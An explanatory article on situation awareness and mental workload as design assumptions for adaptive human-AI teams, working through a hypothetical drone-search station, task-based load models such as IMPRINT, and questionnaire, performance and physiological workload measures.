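# Situation awareness and workload as design assumptions for human-AI teams under time pressure

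## What are situation awareness and workload, and what do designers assume about them?

Situation awareness and workload are terms from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. Workload is the demand that a task places on a person's limited mental capacity. Since the 1970s, engineers and psychologists have proposed machines that estimate an operator's state while the operator flies an aircraft or runs a control room, and take over part of the work when the estimate crosses a limit. The proposal rests on several assumptions about people and about measurement.

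In a hypothetical search, an operator at a ground station supervises six drones looking for a small boat along a stretch of coast. An AI partner (an automated system that can advise the operator or take over part of the work) can plan the drones' routes and sort the images they send back. For the first half hour, two images arrive each minute, and the operator needs ten seconds for each. When the search area narrows, four images arrive each minute and take twelve seconds each, because the boats in them look alike. Headquarters also sends two messages a minute, which take ten seconds each to answer. The operator now has 68 seconds of work every minute and is 80 seconds behind after ten minutes. This is an example of time pressure, which occurs when the time needed for the work approaches or exceeds the time available. Meanwhile, drone four's battery is running down. The station's designer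 has to decide whether the AI partner should step in at this point, and on what evidence.

### Three levels of awareness

*Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), part of a review by the U.S. National Academies, uses human factors researcher Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness, which has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the elements "in the environment within a volume of time and space", level 2 is comprehending what they mean, and level 3 is projecting their status into the near future.

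The operator's awareness of drone four can fail at each level. In a level 1 failure, the operator is zooming in on an image and never sees the battery warning in a corner of the screen. In a level 2 failure, the operator knows the battery is at 30 percent but does not realize that the headwind on the way home makes this too little. In a level 3 failure, the operator understands that the drone must turn back and orders it to, but does not foresee that its departure will open a gap in the search line just where the boat will be in six minutes. A designer who knows only that awareness is "low" cannot tell what help to give, because a louder alarm would fix the first failure but not the third.

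The awareness someone needs also depends on their job. Endsley counts a team as aware when each member has the awareness their own responsibilities require, so the operator need not know everything the AI partner has computed. But the AI partner is part of the situation the operator must be aware of. If it is steering three of the six drones, the operator has to know which three and where they are going next. The National Academies tentatively add that an AI system may need to keep a model of its human teammates' state to do its own work.

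### Workload, overload and underload

Workload is harder to define. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, surveyed more than 500 articles and found no universally accepted definition. Most definitions share a core idea, though, which Wickens describes in terms of supply and demand in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*. Tasks demand mental resources, which are limited. While demand is below capacity, the operator has resources to spare for unexpected events, but performance breaks down once demand exceeds capacity. The point where demand reaches capacity is called the redline, and the region beyond it is overload.

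An operator's reserve is capacity minus demand, and the redline is the point where the two are equal. Both demand and capacity change. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, note that skill and training raise capacity over the long run, while fatigue and extreme working conditions lower it. The same six drones can therefore overload one operator and leave another with time to spare, or overload the same operator only at the end of a shift. For this reason, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, objected to automation set for the average pilot, which takes work away from the superior pilot, who could still have done it.

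The formula also makes the redline look more precise than it is. Wickens lists the lack of a single scale for demand, on which the line could be drawn, among the theory's unsolved problems. One reason is that capacity does not behave like a single pool. An operator whose eyes are fully occupied by video may still cope well with a spoken message, and a single number for load hides that difference. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore want a workload measure to be both sensitive, so that it changes when load changes, and diagnostic, so that it shows which part of the mind is under strain. If the measure isn't diagnostic, a system might respond to too many images by removing radio messages.

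Workload is also different from performance. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that pilots can perform very well under high load, but that doing so takes great effort and may mean neglecting less critical tasks. In the drone station, the operator might keep classifying every image correctly while nobody checks the batteries, and the score on the main task would not reflect the problem.

At the other end of the scale lies underload, workload so low that performance suffers. On the simple formula this should never happen: an operator with almost nothing to do has the largest reserve of all. One explanation, which Longo and colleagues describe under the name of malleable attentional resource theory, is that capacity itself changes with demand. Suppose that an operator normally has 10 units of capacity and that the work falls to 2. If capacity stays at 10, a sudden jump in demand to 6 is easy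 to handle. If capacity has shrunk to 4 during the quiet spell, the same jump puts the operator into overload at a level of demand that would have been comfortable half an hour earlier. (The units are only for illustration; no instrument reads them.)

It is unclear how far to trust this account. *In search of the redline* (Young, 2021) raises the possibility that the theory, and perhaps underload in general, applies only to work with automation. That matters little for an operator with an AI partner, whose work already involves automation. The paper also calls the redlines of overload and underload elusive, which is a more serious problem because a system meant to keep workload between two limits needs both.

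### Why one cannot stand in for the other

Reducing an operator's workload sometimes improves their situation awareness, but not always. An operator who is 80 seconds behind on images has no time to check a battery, and a free minute would help. But an air traffic controller in a heavy rush may be working close to the limit and still know where each aircraft is and where it will be in two minutes, because handling the aircraft keeps that knowledge current. The drone operator in the first, quiet half hour may have almost nothing to do and still not know that the AI partner has moved drone two to another sector.

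Some experimental evidence supports treating situation awareness and workload separately. *Human-AI Team Interaction* (2022), another chapter of the same National Academies review, reports that David Kaber and Endsley found in 2004 that how much of a task the automation performed mainly affected awareness, while the share of time under automated control mainly affected workload. If different design choices affect the two, an estimate of one is a poor substitute for an estimate of the other. A system that measures only workload would miss that an idle operator had lost track of the situation.

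### Help only when needed

Designers used to divide work between people and machines once, at the design stage. Parasuraman and colleagues observe that designers usually automated whatever a computer could do and left the rest to the pilot. This brought real gains, but some pilots lost track of what their systems were doing, and their manual skills faded. A fixed division also suits only some moments of a flight, since a pilot may badly need help with a task during an attack and not need it ten minutes later.

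The systems engineer William Rouse proposed in 1976 that the division of tasks between operator and machine should change during the work, and in 1977 he outlined a way to pass tasks back and forth according to the operator's workload from moment to moment. By 1988 Rouse was calling the idea adaptive aiding, and in the definition that de Greef and Arciszewski quote, the machine helps only "when human performance needs support to meet operational requirements". Rouse recalled that pilots' comments in 1974 and 1975 had ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule", and that by 1987 they were positive but still conservative. In 1992 Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated the approach in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit, and described the design guidance of the time as mostly "armchair" analysis.

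This work led to a distinction between static, adaptable and adaptive automation. Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues (2024) describe the three kinds for the cockpit in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army. Under static automation, the division of work stays as the designer set it. For example, the AI partner plans routes and the operator checks images, whether two images are waiting or forty. Under adaptable automation, the operator can change the division, for instance by pressing a key that passes the image queue to the AI partner. Under adaptive automation, the system changes it, taking the queue when it estimates that the operator is overloaded and returning it when things calm down. The distinction between static and adaptable automation is not sharp, since Vogl and colleagues class an ordinary autopilot as static although the pilot switches it on and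 off. The more important distinction is between adaptable and adaptive automation, which differ in whether the operator or the system decides to change the division of work.

The case for letting the system decide when to take over a task starts from a weakness of adaptable automation, which leaves that decision to the operator. An operator who is already behind has to notice being behind, choose a task to give up and carry out the handoff to the AI partner, which adds work when there is least time for it. De Greef and Arciszewski think such an operator would very likely neglect the switching task. The National Academies accept that operators can become too busy to make the change, but note that people who make it themselves can see it coming and prepare for it. Aircraft makers have generally not moved to adaptive automation, in which the system decides. Vogl and colleagues describe current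 systems as often relying on processes that the pilot selects by hand, and look to sensors that monitor the pilot's body and control movements for the next step.

### How much the machine does

Who decides on a change is one question, and how much authority changes hands is another. Researchers describe the second with levels of automation, scales that run from fully manual work to a machine that acts alone. An author named McDaniel distinguished ten levels in 1988. De Greef and Arciszewski make do with four in their design for a naval command centre, where the crew must identify and watch every ship and aircraft in range. The same four fit the drone station:

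| Level | What the machine does | With an image of a boat |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Forms its own view and shows it on request | The operator can press a key to see the AI partner's label |
| Consent | Compares its view with the operator's and signals any difference | The AI partner flags a boat that the operator has labelled differently |
| Veto | Acts, and alerts the operator, who can intervene | The AI partner labels the boat and announces the label |
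| System | Takes over the task entirely | The AI partner labels the boat without involving the operator |

The names are not standard. In McDaniel's scale, "consent" means the machine displays an action and waits for the pilot's approval before carrying it out, which is much more than flagging a disagreement.

Some researchers reject such scales. According to the National Academies, critics find them unscientific and too tied to a fixed division of work, and object that they treat people and machines as interchangeable. Kaber and Endsley answer that the levels can change over time, and that anyone designing a shared system has to decide how to share control, with or without a scale. The defenders seem right at least that the scales are useful to designers. "The AI partner takes over" means something quite different when the AI gives advice than when it has full control, so an experiment that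 does not state the level is hard to interpret. But a level describes only who does what, not whether the operator can follow it.

### Monitor, estimate, adapt

De Greef and Arciszewski compare the mechanism to an adaptive controller, a device that adjusts its own settings as the thing it controls changes. In their example, an aircraft grows lighter as it burns fuel and needs less thrust to hold the same speed, so the controller changes the rule it uses to feed the engine. In the human version, the operator's mental state corresponds to the aircraft's changing mass, and the division of tasks corresponds to the engine setting.

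In the drone station, the loop would start with the system collecting signals, such as the number of images waiting, the operator's response times or perhaps a heart rate. It uses these to estimate workload and compares the estimate with an acceptable range. If the estimate is above the range, the system passes some images to the AI partner. If it is below, the system gives some back to the operator. Then it measures again. Peter Hancock and Mark Chignell's 1988 model, which Parasuraman and colleagues discuss, adds a step after the comparison, in which the system works out which mental functions are under load before it chooses what to take away.

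The same loop can also use situation awareness. In the naval design, the machine keeps its own picture of the situation alongside the crew's, and when the two differ, it can warn that the crew's may be out of date. If the drone operator has marked a boat as a fishing vessel and the AI partner has classed it as the target, the operator's picture may be out of date, or the AI partner may be wrong.

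The comparison with the aircraft is useful partly because workload differs from an aircraft's mass in three ways. First, an engineer can calculate the mass from the fuel burned, but there is no gauge for workload. Second, mass falls slowly and in one direction, while the drone operator's load can double within a minute. Third, operators manage their own load. Hancock and Chignell describe them planning ahead, rescheduling tasks and postponing parts of them. The operator and the AI partner are then both adjusting the operator's workload, and neither can necessarily predict what the other will do next. For example, an operator may put off the messages to catch up on the images just as the AI partner takes the images away.

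Some adaptive automation avoids the difficulty by not estimating the operator's state. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over a fighter's controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and the National Academies note that it is credited with saving several lives. This trigger does not depend on the pilot's mental state. The system's success is therefore good evidence that a machine can usefully take over in an emergency, but it does not show that a machine can tell when a pilot is overloaded.

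### The assumptions as testable claims

Parasuraman and colleagues, early advocates of the stronger idea, expected adaptive systems to achieve optimal workload "given that the technical problem of dynamic workload measurement can be solved". Thirty years later, the National Academies still wanted research on when the level of automation should change and who should activate the change. The companion chapter on awareness listed as an open question whether an AI system performs better when it has information about the operator's state. A design that intervenes based on estimates of the operator's state depends on six claims, each of which an experiment could disprove.

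1. Load can be estimated during the work. Parasuraman and colleagues ask for a reliable reading from second to second or minute to minute, depending on the mission, by a method that does not get in the pilot's way. The claim fails if the reading comes only after the task, or if it moves for reasons that have nothing to do with load.

2. The estimate forecasts failure. It is not enough for the reading to rise when the work gets harder, because operators can make up for harder work with more effort. A high reading now has to mean more errors or missed events shortly afterwards, and it should predict them better than something far cheaper, such as a count of the images waiting.

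3. A usable threshold exists. There has to be some value at which stepping in does more good than harm, and it has to hold steadily enough across people, tasks and days for a designer to build it in or for the system to learn it. Where the line shifts with every change of operator, the AI partner will interrupt people who are coping and ignore others who are not.

4. Help arrives in time. The delay in forming the estimate plus the time for the handoff must be shorter than the time left before harm is done. If the estimate averages the last 60 seconds and the handoff takes 15, the system can do nothing about a problem that runs its course in 40 seconds, however accurate the estimate is.

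5. Taking work away does not cost awareness. The operator who gives up the images must still know enough about the boats to act on them. The known danger is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been monitoring automation intervene slowly or badly when they have to take over.

6. The operator can absorb the switch. Each handoff is an event that the operator must notice and understand, and it comes by design when they are busiest. If working out what the AI partner has just taken over uses up more attention than the lost task did, the intervention has added to the load it was meant to reduce.

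## How is an operator's load predicted from the tasks alone?

A designer can estimate an operator's load without a sensor on the operator by listing which tasks will arrive, how long each takes and what each demands of the eyes, ears and hands. The designer can do this before the station is built. A running system can repeat the calculation from minute to minute, using the tasks that are actually waiting.

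### Time required over time available

The simplest calculation divides the time the work requires by the time available to do it. In the drone station, two images arrive each minute during the quiet half hour, and each takes ten seconds of work, so the ratio is 20/60, or 0.33. After the search area narrows, 68 seconds of work arrive each minute and the ratio rises to 1.13. When the ratio is above 1, the backlog grows for as long as the rush lasts.

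The practical limit is lower than 1, because an operator who is busy every second has no time for anything unexpected. De Greef and Arciszewski cite a rule of thumb that people should not be occupied for more than 70 to 80 percent of the time. For the drone operator, that means at most 42 to 48 seconds of work a minute.

The result also depends on the length of time over which the designer calculates the ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten minutes of a mission contain 360 seconds of work, which gives a comfortable ratio of 0.6. If 90 of those seconds fall in the fourth minute, the ratio for that minute is 1.5. This is harmless if the work can wait, but does serious harm if some of it is urgent, such as responding to a battery warning. Mitchell (2000), in *Mental Workload and ARL Workload Modeling Tools*, describes a refinement from industrial engineering called scheduling theory,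 which treats the operator as a machine with a list of jobs. It is used to work out the order in which to do the jobs and whether the operator can meet a set criterion, such as a deadline.

Both methods treat every second of work as equally demanding, and neither accounts for doing two tasks at once, although some pairs of tasks are much easier to do together than others.

### Why two visual tasks interfere

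Multiple resource theory is an attempt to explain that difference. Wickens developed it from an analysis of more than 50 studies in which people did two tasks at the same time. Its central idea is that the mind has several partly separate supplies of capacity, and that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same ones. Wickens separates these supplies along four dimensions:

- Stage: perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action.
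- Code: spatial material, such as a map, uses different resources from words.
- Modality: seeing uses different resources from hearing.
- Visual channel: focal vision, which reads text and recognizes objects, differs from ambient vision, which picks up movement and orientation across the whole visual field.

An operator who searches an image while reading a text message uses focal vision for both. If a voice reads the message aloud, the operator can keep looking at the image. The two tasks still compete, since both involve perception and thought, so the theory predicts less interference, but still some.

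Wickens gives a way to score a pair of tasks. Each task gets 0 points for demand if it is automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult. The pair gets another point for each of the four dimensions on which the tasks overlap, so the highest possible total is 8. Suppose the image search is difficult (2) and the message is easy (1). If the message is text, the tasks share a stage, a modality and a visual channel but not a code, because the image is spatial and the message is verbal, so the total is 3 + 3 = 6. If the message is spoken, they share only the stage, and the total is 3 + 1 = 4.

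A slightly modified version of this formula did well in a driving simulator. Participants drove on three kinds of road while doing a second task, presented by ear, on a display at eye level or on a lower display. Wickens reports that, across the nine combinations, the model accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how much the second task impaired drivers' responses to hazards, and 92 percent of the variation in how much driving impaired the second task. It failed to predict how well drivers kept in lane, partly because this version left out ambient vision, which lets a driver glance down and still steer, and partly because drivers protected lane keeping at the expense of everything else. These results rest on only nine averages. The failure matters as much as the success, because the score for a pair of tasks does not show which of the two will suffer.

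Presenting information by sound instead of visually does not reliably help, either. In *Investigation of Multiple Resource Theory Design Principles on Robot Teleoperation*, eleven people, mostly first responders, steered a robot to find and defuse threats while doing a memory task. Presenting either task by sound made no statistically significant difference to performance or workload, though a test this small could easily have missed a modest benefit. Layout and priorities may matter too. *A Computational Multiple Resource Theory Approach to Modeling Dual-Task Interference in VR* (El Iskandarani, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) studied the separate effects of resource conflict, the visual angle between two tasks, and the priority of each.

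### How IMPRINT turns interference into a score

The US Army Research Laboratory built the theory into a program called IMPRINT, the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool. The analyst breaks a mission into tasks, enters their order and likely durations, and assigns each to a crew member. The analyst also rates each task's demand on each mental resource from 0 to 7. On the visual scale that Mitchell reproduces, detecting an image scores 1.0, reading scores 5.9, and scanning or searching scores 7.0. The program then simulates the mission many times with varying task durations and plots each person's load over time.

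In its simpler form, IMPRINT adds up the ratings within each resource for all the tasks under way. A search (7.0) together with reading (5.9) gives a visual load of 12.9, well past the top of the scale for a single task. The more advanced form adds a penalty for conflict. For every pair of demands that compete, it multiplies their sum by a conflict value between 0 (no conflict) and 1 (total conflict). If each of two tasks uses only one resource, with demands *a* and *b* and conflict value *c*, the calculation is:

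load = (a + b) + c × (a + b)

The table applies it to the drone operator's image search and message. The demand ratings come from the scales Mitchell gives, but the conflict values are invented. The example also ignores the thinking and hand movements that both tasks need.

| | Text message | Spoken message |
|---|---|---|
| Demand of the image search | 7.0 (visual) | 7.0 (visual) |
| Demand of the message | 5.9 (visual) | 4.9 (auditory) |
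| Sum of demands | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Conflict value | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Penalty | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| Load | 23.2 | 14.3 |

The demands differ by only one point, so nearly all of the gap comes from the conflict values. The analyst bases those values on research on the particular equipment or accepts the program's defaults.

The analyst also sets a threshold for overload; Mitchell uses 40 as an example. When the load exceeds it, the simulated operator follows a strategy the analyst chose in advance. The operator may carry on regardless (the default), drop the new task, do the tasks one after another, interrupt the current task, or pass work to a colleague or an automated system. The last option lets a designer test adaptive automation in simulation, and an experiment with Army aviators later used IMPRINT's predictions to control the automation itself.

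The threshold for overload is hard to set. Mitchell warns that the scores support only relative comparisons, such as which moments of a mission are busiest. Mitchell and Samms, in *Predicting the Consequences of Workload Management Strategies with Human Performance Modeling*, report that Army modelers had used thresholds of 60, 40 and 7 in different projects and found a single value hard to defend to engineers. In a tank, the driver's load might peak at 200 and the loader's at 60, so a threshold of 40 would classify both as overloaded even in the existing design. The modelers therefore modeled the existing tank first and used its scores as the standard, separately for each crew member and each phase of the mission. This is a sensible way to compare two tanks, but it is less useful to an AI partner that has to decide whether to step in now, because a crew member can be busier than in the old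 tank without being overloaded.

Some evidence suggests that the scores rank situations correctly. Mitchell reports preliminary results from two Air Force experiments in which IMPRINT's predictions correlated with participants' workload ratings. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, tested the program on a NASA simulation in which people track a target with a joystick, watch gauges, retune radios and manage fuel. The easier session had 6 radio calls and the harder one 24. IMPRINT predicted a higher load in the harder session, and the 40 participants also rated their load higher when asked during the task. In a later paper, Rowan reports that such ratings correlated with the program's predictions.

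But the same study shows how much the predicted load depends on the analyst. Rowan built the model twice, once from the program's standard descriptions and once from the ratings of three people with 20 to 100 hours' experience of a similar simulation. For the thinking involved in managing fuel, the standard descriptions gave 1.2 and the experienced users gave 5.8. Between sessions, the predicted average load rose from 38.48 to 41.05 in the model built from standard descriptions, and from 34.13 to 41.15 in the one built from users' ratings. Both models correctly predicted an increase, but they differed on its size. A system would need to know that size to decide how much work to take away. Rowan's studies also found that workload stayed raised for a while after a task switched between manual and automatic control. A model that deletes a task's demands when the AI partner takes over will therefore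 predict too much relief.

### Complexity and switching

IMPRINT needs a rating for every task on every resource, but the cognitive task load model, which Mark Neerincx published in 2003, needs only three quantities. The first is the share of time the tasks occupy, as in the simple ratio. The second is the level of information processing, which is low for practised routines and highest when someone has to reason through an unfamiliar problem. The third is the number of switches between sets of tasks, since people need time and effort to reorient themselves after each one.

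Two drone operators may each be busy for 42 seconds in a minute, one labeling a run of similar images while the other labels an image, answers a message, reroutes a drone around a storm and tries to work out why a fishing boat has turned off its lights. The ratio is 0.7 for both, but the second operator scores higher on the other two factors. Neerincx treats the three factors as the axes of a cube, with overload in the corner where all are high, underload in the corner where all are low and a comfortable region in the middle.

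De Greef and Arciszewski adapted the model to a naval command centre by counting the ships and aircraft in range and, separately, those that were hard to judge, such as unidentified or hostile ones. They tested it on 18 students, who worked through three scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 contacts, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved in a hostile way. The students rated their workload from one to five every 100 seconds, and the average rose significantly from each scenario to the next. This suggests that workload can be estimated from counts a computer already has. The result is weaker evidence for the model itself, because the number of contacts and their difficulty rose together, so a plain count of contacts would have put the three scenarios in the same order.

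### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

The same reasoning gives an answer to a question that matters to anyone paying for a drone station: how many drones to give each operator. The standard formula, which researchers first developed for ground robots, uses two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. The number of vehicles one person can handle, called the fan-out (FO), is:

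FO = NT / IT + 1

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a drone can fly for 300 seconds on its own and then needs 60 seconds of attention. The fan-out is 300/60 + 1 = 6. While the first drone flies unattended, the operator has just enough time to attend to five others.

Six is a very optimistic answer, because it requires the operator to be busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. (This is Paul Mitchell, not the Diane Mitchell who described IMPRINT.) Each drone in the example takes up a sixth of the operator's time, so a 70 percent limit would allow only four.

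Cummings and Mitchell's main objection is that the formula leaves out waiting. Drones do not ask for help in an orderly rotation. When two need attention at once, one has to queue. And an operator who has lost track of a drone may not realize that it needs anything, so it waits until the operator notices. They add both kinds of waiting time (WT) to the time each interaction takes:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

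If each drone in the example waits 15 seconds in the queue on average, the limit falls from 6 to 300/75 + 1 = 5. If it also waits 75 seconds because the operator has not noticed the problem, the limit falls to 300/150 + 1 = 3. The drones are as capable as before and the operator fixes them just as quickly, but waiting has halved the limit, mostly because of lost awareness.

To measure such waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Each participant used one of four displays, with three people per display, and completed an easier and a harder half-hour session. On average, dealing with a problem took 81.5 seconds, waiting in the queue took 35.0 seconds, and waits due to lost awareness took 263.7 seconds. Lost awareness made up 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session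 and 72 percent in the harder one. When the researchers put the waits from the harder session into the formula, the predicted limit fell by between 36 and 67 percent, depending on the display. The drop was smallest with the most automated display, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds.

These figures deserve some caution. Only three people used each display, and the researchers inferred lost awareness when a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing about it or anything else. An operator who had seen the problem and was thinking it over before touching the mouse would have counted as unaware. The number of drones also stayed at four throughout, so the experiment measured the formula's inputs but did not test its result. Cummings and Mitchell present that result as an upper limit on how many vehicles someone can control,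 not as a forecast. Still, queues would be the bigger problem only if the measured waits from lost awareness were several times too long, and a model that leaves out those waits will overestimate how many drones each operator can control.

One of the four displays predicted workload itself, highlighting future periods when several drones would need the operator at once and suggesting ways to spread out the work. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, a fuller report of the experiment, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) found that this display produced the worst performance of the four. Its users kept trying to perfect the whole schedule, which was extra work that the prediction did not include. They did this instead of dealing with the next few minutes, and lost track of their drones.

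### Forecasting workload with simulated users

All these methods need someone to supply times or ratings for each task. In a new approach, an AI agent attempts the task and estimates how demanding a person would find it. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast scores on the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire people normally fill in after a task. It has six scales, each from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

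The researchers recruited 162 people and gave each one of three kinds of work: writing an e-mail from an attached document, buying items on a website, or solving a mystery by questioning a chatbot. Everyone did a basic version, a version with a more complex task, and a version with a clumsier presentation, such as a website that showed item names only when the mouse hovered over them. An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the same tasks. The researchers tried four sets of instructions and got the best results by telling the agent to imagine being a human and having it carry out the task before rating it.

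With those instructions, the correlation between the agent's average scores and people's reached 0.834 for the chatbot task, the highest of the three. That looks impressive, but the comparison mixed all six scales together. A forecaster who knew only that office work takes more mental than physical effort would already get some of the way there. The total scores, out of 600, show more clearly what a designer could do with the forecasts:

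| Task | Rated by | Basic version | More complex task | Clumsier presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | People | 287.9 | 317.6 | 308.4 |
| E-mail | Agent | 57.2 | 92.2 | 111.5 |
| Website | People | 121.7 | 158.4 | 200.7 |
| Website | Agent | 118.8 | 184.7 | 150.3 |
| Chatbot | People | 276.5 | 344.9 | 314.4 |
| Chatbot | Agent | 102.2 | 137.9 | 133.2 |

The agent always correctly rated the two modified versions as harder than the basic one. But it rated the e-mail and chatbot tasks far too low, and it ranked the two modified versions of the website in the wrong order. People found the clumsy website much harder than the complex one, so a designer who relied on the agent would have fixed the wrong problem. The agent's explanations did not mention the hidden item names, which may partly explain the error. The agent also reversed the order for the e-mail task, but the difference between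 people's two scores there was small and may have been due to chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 also reversed the e-mail order.

Kuo and colleagues suggest calibrating the agent's scores against human ones, which greatly reduced the average error. They fitted and checked the calibration on the same scores, though, so the error on a new task could be larger. The calibration stretches and shifts the scores without changing their order, so it cannot correct the mistake about the website. Kuo and colleagues therefore recommend using agents to compare a design with its own earlier version, and advise caution in comparing two different modifications. The study also leaves a gap for work under time pressure, because the forecasts give one score for a whole task and none of the three tasks resembled work in a control room.

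### What the task list leaves out

A load calculated from the tasks alone is the same for everyone who does them, so it omits, most obviously, skill. If a practised operator needs 40 seconds to deal with a drone instead of 60, the simple formula gives a limit of 8.5 drones instead of 6. A designer can enter different times for novices and experts, but has to know in advance who will be on duty. Even a little practice can matter. In Rowan's first study, half of the participants had four extra five-minute practice runs, and they scored higher than the others (94.5 against 92.3) on identical tasks, although IMPRINT had produced a single forecast for both groups. They rated their own workload no lower, so practice had changed their performance more than how loaded they felt.

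Fatigue is harder to allow for, because it changes during the shift. Forty-two seconds of work a minute gives a ratio of 0.7 in both the first hour and the eighth, however tired the operator is. An analyst could lengthen the task times towards the end of the shift, but would need to know by how much for that operator on that day.

Operators also choose how to work, as the drivers did when they prioritized lane keeping and let their performance on other tasks decline. IMPRINT can represent such strategies only if the analyst writes a rule for the simulated operator to follow. A real operator may not follow that rule and may, for example, spend five minutes rearranging a schedule that was already good enough.

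The task list also leaves out extra effort. An operator who tries harder may get through a predicted overload without errors, but the list would not show how long they could keep it up.

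## How is load read from the operator, and do the measures agree?

A task list shows what the work demands, but not how much load it puts on the operator. Researchers measure that load by asking operators about it, scoring their performance, observing their behavior or recording signals from their bodies. These four kinds of measure often don't rise and fall together, so a designer can't simply pick the most convenient one.

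### Asking the operator

The NASA-TLX is one of the most widely used workload questionnaires. Operators rate their workload on six scales. In the original version, they also judge which scales mattered most, and those judgements set the weights for averaging the ratings. Many researchers skip that step and use the plain average. Both versions rely on people being able to notice and report how hard they are working.

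An average score may not show what kind of load someone was under. In *REVELIO*, Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2025) gave the questionnaire to 37 people after two video games and after the n-back, a memory test in which people judge whether the current item matches the one shown n steps earlier. The memory test stood out for mental demand and the games for time pressure. Either mental demand or time pressure could raise a drone operator's average, but the operator would need different help in each case.

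The questionnaire also comes too late for an AI partner that has to act during the work. Short ratings are faster. In a trial reported in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) asked delivery-drone pilots twice in every ten minutes to rate seven kinds of load, such as thinking, looking and speaking, from 1 to 7. But each rating interrupts the work. When the researchers modeled the pilots' work in IMPRINT, answering the researchers' questions produced most of the predicted load from speaking and listening.

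Factors other than the task, such as personality and unfamiliarity, can also affect ratings. Many of the drone pilots said the first ten minutes felt harder because they did not know what to expect.

### Performance on the main task and on a second one

Errors and response times are easy to collect because most control systems already log them. They can indicate load because, under the theory of supply and demand, performance should fall once demand exceeds capacity. Oppelt and colleagues cite a fuller pattern from earlier research, in which performance improves as load rises from a very low level, stays flat through the normal range and falls in overload. Load can hardly be inferred from performance in the normal range, which is a serious gap for a system meant to step in before things go wrong.

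Researchers can estimate an operator's load by adding a small second task, such as pressing a key at every tone, and asking the operator to put the main work first. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator classifying images answers the tone in 0.4 seconds during a quiet half hour and in 1.1 seconds during a rush. The researcher infers that the main work left less spare capacity during the rush, even if the operator still classified every image correctly.

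Multiple resource theory explains why the choice of second task matters. Responding to a tone uses hearing, so it may not reveal an overload that is almost entirely visual. A flashing light would compete with the images, but it would also slow the search it was meant to measure. The operator may also ignore the instruction about priorities. One remedy is to time a minor job that is already part of the work, such as the drone operator's replies to routine messages from headquarters. This adds no load, but with two messages a minute it gives a new reading only about every 30 seconds.

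### Speech and gaze

Speech gives a faster reading. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (Fortune, Adams and Heard, 2025) presents an estimator that analyzes five seconds of sound at a time, moving the window forward one second at each step. It calculates the loudness and pitch of the voice, the share of the time someone is speaking and the number of syllables per second. A neural network turns these into a speech-workload estimate from about 0 to 4.

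The score represents only the load of speaking, one part of the operator's workload. The estimator returns zero when it detects no voice, so a drone operator too busy to answer headquarters would score lowest just when help might be most useful. Stress can also change the voice's pitch and loudness.

Eye trackers record where an operator looks and for how long. Operators should search more when they have more to watch, but the screen layout also affects how often they fix their gaze. In the trial with delivery drones, the pilots had to watch for aircraft with people on board. With the larger drone fleet, they fixed their gaze 18 percent more often when two of these aircraft appeared than when one did. Adams and colleagues attributed this mainly to the distance between the two aircraft on the display, since the pilots could not take in both at once.

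### Brain, pupil and heart

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers focus on theta waves, which repeat four to seven times a second and tend to strengthen over the front of the head when someone concentrates hard. Alpha waves, which are slightly faster, tend to weaken, but they also change with fatigue and rest. Some experiments have used EEG to trigger automation for air traffic controllers. Its main weakness is that movement interferes with the recording. *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation* (Yim, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), a study of people reading charts, limited eye and hand movements by allowing only mouse clicks and keeping the answer buttons in one place, restrictions that someone watching six drones could not work under.

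Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also widen in dim light. The heart and sweat glands respond to effort through the part of the nervous system that prepares the body for action, which fear and exercise also activate. Both also respond slowly, and heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats, needs 30 seconds or more to show a change.

Oppelt and colleagues compared many of these signals on the same people. They combined recordings from 83 participants, who between them did the n-back, drove in a simulator and played two games, cooking meals against the clock in *Overcooked! 2* and flying a broom through rings in *Hogwarts Legacy*. They trained neural networks to tell low from high load using 40 seconds of signal at a time. The score in the table is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen high-load stretch a higher load estimate than a randomly chosen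 low-load one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | N-back | Driving | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Eye movement | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Heart (electrocardiogram) | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Sweat glands | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Facial expression | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Body signals, eyes and face together | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

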